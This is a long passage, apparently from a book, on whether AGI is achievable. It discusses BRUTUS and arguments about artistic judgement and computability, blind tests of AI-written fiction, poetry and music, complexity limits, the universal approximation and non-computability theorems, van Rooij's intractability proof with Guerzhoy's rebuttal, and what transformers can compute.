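Selmer Bringsjord, whose busy beaver argument came up earlier, did claim an advantage for people. He and David Ferrucci, a researcher at IBM, built BRUTUS, a program that writes short stories about betrayal. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa (2000) describes how it works in *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, his review of their book about the program. Bringsjord and Ferrucci first defined betrayal exactly, in terms of the actions, goals and beliefs of the betrayer and the betrayed. BRUTUS chooses characters and a setting that fit the definition. It then works out a plot from rules about how people behave, such as a rule that members of a thesis committee sign when the chairman asks them to. Finally, it arranges the events with a story grammar and turns them into sentences.

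In one BRUTUS story, Professor Hart promises to sign Dave Striver's dissertation. At the defence, the other examiners sign, but Hart sits motionless. Later he is alone in his office, "saddened by Dave's failure", trying to think how he could help. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, in the digital media blog Grand Text Auto (2008), points out that the ending shows Hart has lied to himself about his betrayal. Wardrip-Fruin thought BRUTUS's stories went far beyond those of the earlier programs he had discussed. One of BRUTUS's stories fooled a book agent in an informal test by the *Sunday Times*, according to Brown Alumni Magazine's *The End of Writer's Block* (2007).

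Bringsjord and Ferrucci didn't regard BRUTUS as creative. They had picked betrayal because they already knew that it interests readers, so, as de Sousa puts it, the interestingness was "canned". They argued that no program could recognise interesting stories in general:

1. The set of all interesting stories is productive, so no algorithm can tell for every story whether it belongs to the set.
2. People can tell, quickly and routinely.
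3. People can therefore decide something that no algorithm can decide.

They took this to refute the Church–Turing thesis. To support the claim about people, Bringsjord says that any normal person can do it, and he invites the reader to "Try it yourself!" The logician Peter Smith (2007), in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, replies that the thesis covers only what people can calculate by following a step-by-step procedure. Someone who finds a story interesting cannot observe whether she reached that verdict by such a procedure. So even if people could judge every story correctly, that would not refute the thesis.

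Smith's reply doesn't save the parity argument, because the human limit premise covers whatever people do, whether or not they follow rules. If people could judge every story correctly and no algorithm could, that premise would be false.

Smith also asks how definite the idea of an interesting story is. A set must either include or exclude each story, but a teenager may stay up all night with a vampire romance that her grandfather abandons after ten pages. If one of them is wrong, people are not reliable judges of which stories are interesting, and Bringsjord and Ferrucci's claim about people fails. If "interesting" just means interesting to a particular reader, the teenager can't be wrong about what interests her, but there is no longer any reason to call the set productive. It contains the stories her brain responds to in a certain way, and whether an algorithm could predict those responses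 is the point in dispute.

The argument also works only if people can judge infinitely many stories. The judgments a person makes in one lifetime are always computable, so one has to imagine a reader with unlimited time, as one does for a person doing arithmetic. Unlimited time doesn't change the sum of two numbers, but it may well change whether a story is interesting, since people find a story dull partly because they run out of patience with it. Nobody knows what a reader with infinite patience would find boring, so it is hard to say what would make her judgments correct.

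### A program that learns to judge

Bringsjord and Ferrucci deliberately built BRUTUS with explicit rules and logic rather than neural networks. They wanted to understand how a storyteller works, and thought a network's success would be impenetrable. De Sousa replied that the brain may be impenetrable in the same way. People learn to recognise creative work without knowing how they do it, and neural networks are good at learning to recognise things that nobody can define. He suggested combining a program that produces many variations with a trained network that selects the good ones, much as evolution does.

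Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) have since built something close to this. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, they collected 4,729 judgements of which of two pieces of writing was better. Leading language models predicted these judgements barely better than chance, while a model trained for the task agreed with 74% of them. They then had a program generate several revisions of a draft and used the trained model to choose among them. Nine experienced writers preferred the model's choices 66% of the time.

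The result shows that a machine can learn some of what experienced readers know about good prose, including things they would struggle to put into rules. The judge was right only 74% of the time, but no judge could score 100% when people disagree with one another. The result doesn't show that one program could judge every story, though people haven't shown that they can do that either.

Even if Bringsjord and Ferrucci were right, artistic judgement would still be a function, but one that people could compute and machines couldn't. Critics who say that no such function exists are making a different claim.

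### The urinal and the red canvases

In 1917 Marcel Duchamp bought a porcelain urinal, signed it "R. Mutt", and submitted it to an exhibition in New York. The organisers had promised to show anything a paying member sent in, but they refused to show it. In 2004, a poll of 500 people in the British art world chose it as the most influential work of modern art. The judgment changed because artists, partly influenced by Duchamp, had changed the standard by which people judge such things, not because of the object's shape. A function gives exactly one output for each input, but the same urinal seems to have received two different judgments.

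The philosopher Arthur Danto posed a version of the problem that doesn't depend on the passage of time. In 1964 Andy Warhol exhibited plywood boxes painted to look like cartons of Brillo soap pads. In *The Artworld*, published that year, Danto asked why Warhol's boxes were art when the cartons in a supermarket were not. He concluded that the difference lay in a background of artistic theory and knowledge of art history, which the eye can't see.

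Danto's *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981) begins with a row of identical red canvases. One is a history painting of the Red Sea, after the Israelites have crossed and the water has closed over the Egyptians. Another is a clever Moscow landscape called *Red Square*, and a third is a still life of a red tablecloth. One more is just a thing with red paint on it, not a work of art.

These examples show that no function of an object's appearance alone can tell art from everything else. But if the input also includes who made the object, when, under what title and in response to which earlier works, each of Danto's canvases has a different input. The inputs for the urinal of 1917 and the urinal of 2004 also differ, because the 2004 input includes almost a century of art that Duchamp influenced. Likewise, the answer to "What did I just say?" is a function of the whole conversation.

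A critic could answer that the function has no value for some works until future artists decide what counts as art. This may be true of a work's status, but the function premise concerns what an artist does, and an artist doesn't confer status on her own work. Duchamp chose a urinal, signed it and submitted it to an exhibition. His experience by then included an episode in 1912, when his fellow Cubists objected to his *Nude Descending a Staircase* and he had to take it home from a Paris exhibition. He couldn't calculate what people would think of the urinal in 2004, and a machine that matched him wouldn't need to either.

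### Who makes the choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, a 2024 *New Yorker* essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang defined art as "something that results from making a lot of choices". Wych, in *On AI, Art, and Science*, quotes his example of someone who asks an image generator for a knight in armour fighting a dragon. That person has made very few of the choices a painter makes. The program takes most of the others from similar pictures online, so Chiang thinks the person can't claim credit for the result.

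Chiang accepts that people can make art with these programs if they work hard enough. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images to get 20 for an exhibition. Because much of that exhibition came from Miller's choices, it is poor evidence of what the program could do alone.

The argument about credit is convincing about the person who types the prompt, but it leaves open whether the program chooses anything. A language model selects every word of a 10,000-word story. Chiang would say that these selections aren't choices in his sense, because he thinks language requires an intention to communicate and that models have none. If so, the same 10,000 words would be art when a person wrote them and not when a model did, rather like Danto's canvases. A reader couldn't test this claim by reading the story, because it is about where the words came from.

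Wych accepts that the programs make choices, but finds their work hollow because they have no taste, or at best a trained preference for the innocuous. Developers can change that preference. Wych also reports having done his own best work in a state close to surrender, with little deliberate choosing, and observes that nobody can really account for their own taste, such as his long-standing dislike of death metal. If people's taste comes from influences they didn't choose and can't explain, it is hard to see why a trained preference couldn't count as taste.

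Much of this disagreement arises because "making art" covers several activities. An artist produces objects, such as poems, pictures and recordings. She judges which works are good, including her own drafts. She also takes part in a tradition as a person, responding to earlier artists, tiring of one style and looking for another, and drawing on her own life.

Making art objects and judging them are cognitive tasks with results that others can compare, so a machine that couldn't do them as well as people would not be AGI. Some of what an artist does in a tradition also depends on capability, such as developing a style over decades or persuading other people to accept a new standard. But having grown up in Dublin is not a task, and a machine could not acquire that history by becoming more capable. Similarly, a leading expert accepted Han van Meegeren's forgeries from the 1930s as the work of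 Vermeer, which was evidence of van Meegeren's skill but did not make him a seventeenth-century painter.

The painter Harold Cohen's program AARON shows that a program can produce art without developing a style itself. Cohen worked on AARON from the early 1970s until his death in 2016, and museums exhibited its drawings. Its work moved from abstract shapes to figures and plants, and later to colour, because Cohen grew tired of the drawings and rewrote the program.

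### Blind tests of poetry and fiction

Most experiments on AI art compare finished works. Porter and Machery (2024) ran a well-known one on poetry. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used ChatGPT 3.5. They asked the model for poems in the style of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each instead of picking the best. Each of 1,634 participants then saw five real and five generated poems for one poet and guessed which were which. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance.

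A second group of 696 people rated the generated poems higher on qualities such as beauty and rhythm. People who thought a poem came from an AI rated it lower. Few of the participants read much poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that participants liked the generated poems because they were easier to understand, and took the difficulty of the human poems as a sign of machine-made nonsense. So the study shows that a weak model could please casual readers, but not that it could write as well as T. S. Eliot.

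Experts reached a very different verdict. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty et al., 2024), ten creative writing experts applied 14 tests of creativity to 48 stories, some by professional authors and the rest by language models. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' did.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested newer models against professional-level writers who had trained for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree for literary authors. The writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them.

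The outcome depended on how the researchers prepared the model. When they gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, both for quality and for closeness to the author's style. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of the author it had to imitate. After that, the experts preferred the AI passages on both counts, by a wide margin for style and a smaller one for quality. Fine-tuning had removed features, such as frequent clichés, that made the earlier passages recognizable as AI-written. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

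In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 expert judges compared human and AI passages. They chose the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when the models had been given only instructions and examples, but chose the AI passage in 62% after the models were fine-tuned. In interviews afterwards, some of the writers said this had made them doubt their own sense of what good writing is. Their doubts make it harder to claim that people can simply tell which stories are interesting, since these writers had years of training in doing so.

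These results are much stronger evidence than the poetry study, because the judges were experts and the human competitors were skilled. But the writers were working in someone else's style, which few of them would choose to be judged on. People also did a good deal of work for the model by selecting the authors, setting the assignments and preparing the books, and the model needed everything an author had published before it could compete. A short passage also doesn't test whether a writer can sustain a plot or develop a character over 300 pages.

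### Labels, pictures and songs

Knowing where a work came from changes how people judge it. Haverals and Martin (2025) tested this in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They showed 556 people passages by Queneau alongside versions by GPT-4. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. A "human" label raised people's preference for a passage by 13.7 percentage points. Among 13 AI models given the same task, the effect was 34.3 points.

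The swapped labels show that the effect comes from the label rather than from anything on the page. It could be prejudice, but Danto held that it can be reasonable to respond differently to identical objects with different histories. Most people would value a letter from a friend less if they learned that a program had written it. The strong effect on AI models is harder to defend this way, and it is a reason for caution in using them as judges.

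The results of picture tests depend heavily on who selects the pictures. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 11,000 people to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. The median score was 60%, and professional artists averaged 66%. The two most-liked pictures were both by AI. But Alexander had left out AI pictures that looked obviously artificial, so his test measured the best results of image generators, as chosen by a careful human editor. The first result from a single prompt would probably do worse.

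In a 2025 survey that the streaming company Deezer commissioned from the pollster Ipsos, 9,000 people heard three tracks each, and 97% misidentified at least one as AI or human. This is the source of the most quoted figure about AI music, that 97% of listeners can't tell AI songs from human ones. Someone guessing at random would misidentify at least one track 87.5% of the time, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds, although it does suggest that the tracks misled people.

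*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful experiment. The researchers used songs that ordinary users had made with Suno, a commercial music generator, so they couldn't pick songs that suited their purposes. Each listener heard pairs of one AI song and one human song and had to say which was which. Listeners did better when the two songs were similar than when they were paired at random, and they often relied on the vocals and on technical flaws. However, telling songs apart is different from judging which is better, since a listener could identify the AI song every time and still like it more.

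### What a blind vote can measure

A blind vote is a good way to compare works because it prevents people from marking one down just for being artificial. If experts prefer a machine's passages without knowing which ones it wrote, then the machine has matched the writers at producing passages of that kind. The comparison would be pointless if we insisted that the machine's passages must be worse because of how they were produced.

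Votes on single works can miss differences between whole collections, though. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were also more alike. A reader would have to see many of the stories together, as a publisher might, to notice the similarity.

Blind votes also favour work that succeeds by existing standards. Duchamp's urinal would have lost a blind vote in 1917 to almost any competent landscape. The fine-tuned models in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's experiment succeeded by standards that 50 authors had already established, so their success is little evidence that a model could establish a new one. A machine would need to do that to match the best human artists, but not to match ordinary professionals, since most human writers never establish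 a new standard.

Testing whether a machine could do that would take years, not one assignment. The machine would have to choose its own subjects and discard its own failures, without a person selecting the results. Other artists would then have to decide whether anything it had made was worth borrowing.

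## Whether a computable skill can be built or learned in practice

Driverless taxis and fine-tuned writing models show that machines can acquire some skills whose rules nobody can write down. The reach premise is the broader claim that, with feasible resources, engineers can program or machines can learn every function AGI needs. Computability alone doesn't establish this, because the definition of a computable function puts no limit on time, memory or data.

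### Computable tasks that nobody can finish

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The player must move all the other disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A program of a few lines can list the moves for any n.

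A computer that printed a billion moves a second would need about 585 years to list the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks. With 500 disks, the list has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ moves. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) cites an estimate from cosmology that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits. Each move takes at least one bit to write down, so by that estimate no physical machine could finish the 500-disk list, although the task is computable.

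Other tasks have short answers that are hard to find. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, but when the numbers are large, every known method for recovering them from their product takes an ordinary computer far longer. Many people can multiply 43 by 37 in their heads to get 1,591, but few could find the factors of 1,591 as quickly.

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. They call it inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The class P contains the problems that efficient algorithms can solve, and the class NP contains those whose solutions efficient algorithms can check. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is in NP. It is also NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one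 for every problem in NP. Almost all specialists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

A learner may also have too few examples. If the right action depends on 40 yes-or-no facts, there are about a trillion possible situations, and a learner who has seen a billion of them has seen fewer than one in a thousand. Without some assumption about how situations resemble one another, those examples give no information about the rest. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

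### Costs and the argument about minds

Aaronson argues that these resource requirements matter more than computability to questions about minds. He assumes that any conversation two people could have fits within 10²⁰ bits, a very generous limit. There are then only finitely many possible conversations, so a table like the one Block imagined could in principle hold every reply. Computability theory therefore can't show that machines must fail Turing's imitation game.

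A critic can still claim that any program able to pass the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If that is true, Penrose's conclusion holds in practice, because no computer in the observable universe could simulate a brain. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for the claim. He also sees little hope of proving it, since mathematicians can't yet prove even that P and NP differ.

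The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a variation in which an efficient program for human conversation exists, but finding it takes exponential resources. This variation challenges the reach premise more directly, because it could be true even if the other three premises are true.

People have no advantage over machines on the standard hard problems. If people could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, they could also factor enormous numbers, and they can't. Aaronson therefore considers two other possible advantages. Writing poetry might be hard in a different way, because there might be no efficient method even for recognising a great poem. Or people might be better at noticing patterns that make a search unnecessary. For example, a person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. The logic solvers of 2011 would try one arrangement after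 another, taking a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

A critic who wanted to use this as an argument against machines would have to show that no efficient program could ever notice such patterns. That claim looks harder to believe now than it did in 2011, because AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had missed.

### What universal approximation promises

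Most current AI systems are neural networks, and people often cite a theorem about them as a reason to think they can learn anything. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed "activation function" to the total. A common choice, ReLU, changes negative numbers to 0 and leaves others unchanged.

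The universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function on a bounded region that includes its edges and any margin of error, some neural network stays within that margin throughout the region. The classical version, stated in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021), holds exactly when the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of networks of any depth, with any activation function whose graph is not a straight line.

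A simple example shows why the theorem is plausible. The graph of a network with one input and one layer of ReLU units is made of straight segments, and each unit can add a bend. If ten segments of equal width join points on the curve x² between 0 and 1, they approximate it with an error of at most 0.0025. With a hundred segments, the error is at most 0.000025.

The same method becomes unworkable with many inputs, for the same reason the table for the 10-by-10 camera was too large to build. The theorem still guarantees that a network exists, but not that anyone could build it.

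A skill that has a compact program also has a compact network. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* shows how to turn a circuit of elementary operations into a network whose size depends on the size of the circuit. On a digital computer, the network can even reproduce the circuit exactly, according to *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025). The number of layers can greatly affect how large the network must be. *Rosenblatt's First Theorem and Frugality of Deep Learning* compares a deep and a shallow network that solve the same maze puzzle. For a puzzle of width n, the number of units grows as n² in the deep network and at least as fast as n!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, in the shallow one. When n is 10, n² is 100 and n! is 3,628,800.

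The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* describes a task in which a network compares two strings of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of places where both have a 1 is odd. A compact deep network can do this exactly, but in simulations it was much harder to find by training than a larger, shallow one. Adding a few units helped. So did connecting the first layer to suit the problem, which gave the learner a better inductive bias.

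### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

The mathematician Anders Hansen and his colleagues have proved that for certain problems a good neural network exists but no algorithm can find it, so training cannot produce it. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2021) considers reconstructing an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as MRI scanners do to save time. Standard methods define the right image as the solution of a minimisation problem, and a network that gives this solution always exists.

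For any whole number K above 2, though, there are classes of these problems for which no training algorithm, even one that makes random choices, has a better than even chance of producing a network correct to K digits. Some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits but may need arbitrarily many training examples, and another can reach K − 2 digits with a limited number.

A simpler problem shows how this can happen. A shopper wants to buy a kilogram of rice as cheaply as possible from two shops. The prices are real numbers with endless digits, and she can ask for as many digits as she likes. If one shop is cheaper, the right answer is to buy the whole kilogram there. If the prices are equal, any split is right.

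Suppose the first million digits agree. She can't keep asking until they differ, because the prices may be equal and then she would never finish. But if she stops and chooses a split, the unread digits could still make either shop cheaper, and her split is at least half a kilogram away from one of the two possible right answers. Buying half from each shop is never more than half a kilogram wrong, so that is the best accuracy she can guarantee.

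The difficulty comes from having to act on a finite number of digits. Colbrook and colleagues note that their theorem applies even to a machine that can solve the halting problem. It would also apply to a person who had to find the network from the same data, so it gives humans no advantage over machines.

The error may also be harmless. A shopper who picks the wrong shop may overpay by an immeasurably small fraction of a penny, yet she still fails by the theorem's standard, which is distance from the exact solution. The error matters more in medical imaging, because two quite different images can fit the measurements almost equally well when only one of them shows the tumour.

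Images from real scanners usually have extra structure that removes the obstacle. Most natural images are sparse, meaning a few large numbers in a suitable code describe them almost completely. For such images and a suitable pattern of measurements, Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that builds accurate networks. In tests on MRI images, these networks also remained stable when the researchers searched for small disturbances that would ruin the result.

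Bastounis and colleagues prove a similar result for sorting inputs into two classes. Their examples use networks of a fixed size and stripes that become steadily narrower towards one edge. The theorem requires a minimum number of training examples, found by adding 1 to the width of each hidden layer, multiplying the results together, and tripling the product. For a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, the minimum is about 3 × 10³⁰ examples, far more than anyone could collect.

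These theorems also assume that inputs are exact real numbers. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) shows that under this assumption even very simple classification tasks are non-computable. For example, no algorithm can decide for every real number whether it is at least 0, because a number whose digits have all been 0 so far could still be slightly negative.

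They also prove that these obstacles disappear when the inputs and weights come from a fixed set of rounded values. A digital photograph with 256 levels of brightness is already rounded, and text needs no rounding, so most tasks people give AI systems don't meet the conditions for non-computability. Boche and colleagues caution that no algorithm can determine in general whether the rounded values faithfully represent the original problem. A rounded problem may still take far too long to solve.

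### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that machines can't feasibly learn to behave like people from examples. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, that responds appropriately to new situations slightly more often than chance:

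Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those appropriate in situation s, and n measures the size of the situations. If 20 of 100 possible replies are appropriate, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time, and a program that succeeds 21% of the time might be good enough. The margin over random guessing, ε(n), can be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, but its chance of finding one must also be non-negligible.

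Van Rooij and colleagues' proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. The solver receives samples that each pair a string x with a single bit y. Either some short, efficient program always predicts y correctly from x, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must decide which is true.

1. Suppose some efficient method M can do what Dr Ingenia wants.
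2. Give M samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. If a perfect short program exists, M can find a program that does noticeably better than chance. If none exists, M can't, because no short program does.
4. Test M's program on new samples. Its score reveals which case holds.

M would then solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, so M almost certainly doesn't exist. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* concludes that creating human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" and that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

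In reply, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the error lies in the distribution D. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the second step uses it on samples that may have nothing to do with people. The step is valid only if M is assumed to learn from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Under that assumption, the theorem shows only that no efficient method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

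Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by replacing human behaviour in the proof with labelled photographs from the standard ImageNet collection. The proof works the same way, so it would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above the midpoint of the scale.

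Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy answers that a great many of these are still unlike anything people do. In one example, the "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. Human behaviour has much more structure. Someone predicting a person's chess moves, for example, can rule out most combinations in advance because they break the rules.

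A repaired proof would need an exact definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. One argument for doing without a definition is that people can carry out any algorithm, including algorithms that can't be learned from their outputs. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they use paper, their notes can go into the training data and make learning easier. A learner could not predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but neither can people who don't have the key.

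The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions engineers make whenever they choose a network's design. The networks that learned ImageNet, for instance, had connections arranged to detect the same feature anywhere in a picture. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, van Rooij said in a talk that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

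Guerzhoy's objection to the proof is correct, but he doesn't claim that learning human behaviour is tractable. Later cognitive science papers still cite the theorem as established, though it doesn't settle whether such learning is tractable.

### Children and evolution

Children learn to talk and behave like the adults around them in a few years, which seems to refute the claim that human behaviour is intractable to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues, who make this claim, could reply that a child starts with assumptions, because she inherits a brain that evolution has shaped. They accept that cognition is possible, and they regard the idea that it is a form of computation as useful for building theories. They object to "makeism", the attempt to build models that mimic human intelligence.

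With that reply, the theorem still holds but covers fewer cases. If a child's inherited brain makes human behaviour learnable, then some inductive bias is good enough, and it remains open whether engineers can find one. Current language models seem to have a much weaker bias than children do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The comparison isn't quite fair, since children also see, touch and ask questions, but the difference is more than 100,000-fold.

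Evolution found the child's bias without understanding the problem. *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes from this that the algorithms for abstract reasoning can't be too hard to discover. Commenters object that evolution used an immense amount of physical trial and error, and that its success proves only that discovery is possible. The post's defenders reply that people needed far fewer trials to design engines and computer chips, which evolution never produced.

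Nobody can yet calculate whether four billion years is a long or short time for evolution to produce a brain, even with the mathematical theory of evolution's speed that Leslie Valiant began. Gödel wrote in 1972 that he expected a mathematical proof that the laws of physics could not plausibly have formed a human body within geological time. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer this view to the consensus of biologists, and notes that simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Evolution shows that the search can succeed on one planet, but a similar search might still require more resources than any laboratory could have.

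### What language models can compute

Engineers have recently focused mostly on transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens and passes it through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position can gather information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model produces probabilities for the next token.

A transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is, which limits what it can compute in one pass. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one pass through a standard transformer with realistic numerical precision can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can, where each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Such circuits can add and multiply long numbers, but they probably can't carry out arbitrarily long chains of steps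 in which each step depends on the one before.

Suppose a transformer is given a row of five cups and a long list of instructions for swapping them. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no fixed transformer can work out the final order in one pass for lists of every length. This limit is mild, because a large enough network can handle any given length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list requires only a fixed number of extra layers.

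Writing down intermediate steps also removes the limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it reads on the next pass, so it can record the order of the cups after every swap and work out only one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that, in an idealised model, transformers that can write a polynomial number of steps solve exactly the problems in P. A few steps help only a little, but a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough to track the cups.

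With unlimited storage, language models can do everything a Turing machine can. Dale Schuurmans demonstrated this in 2023 by connecting one of Google's language models to an external memory and prompting it to imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, without changing the model's weights. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved in 2025 that a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate any Turing machine if it can read back over enough of its own text. The length it needs corresponds to the amount of tape the Turing machine uses.

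However, a machine can be universal without being intelligent. The one that Schuurmans imitated has a table with only 30 entries. It can run a program for any computable skill, but someone has to supply the program. Like the universal approximation theorem, a language model's universality shows that a solution exists but not how to find it, so training still has to find it.

Real models also make mistakes, which the theorems don't account for. These mistakes accumulate over many steps, as in a long plan. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that leading models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few disks but failed completely once there were too many. Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave each model call only one move to make and had several calls vote on it. They also supplied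 the rule for choosing the next move, so the models didn't have to discover one.
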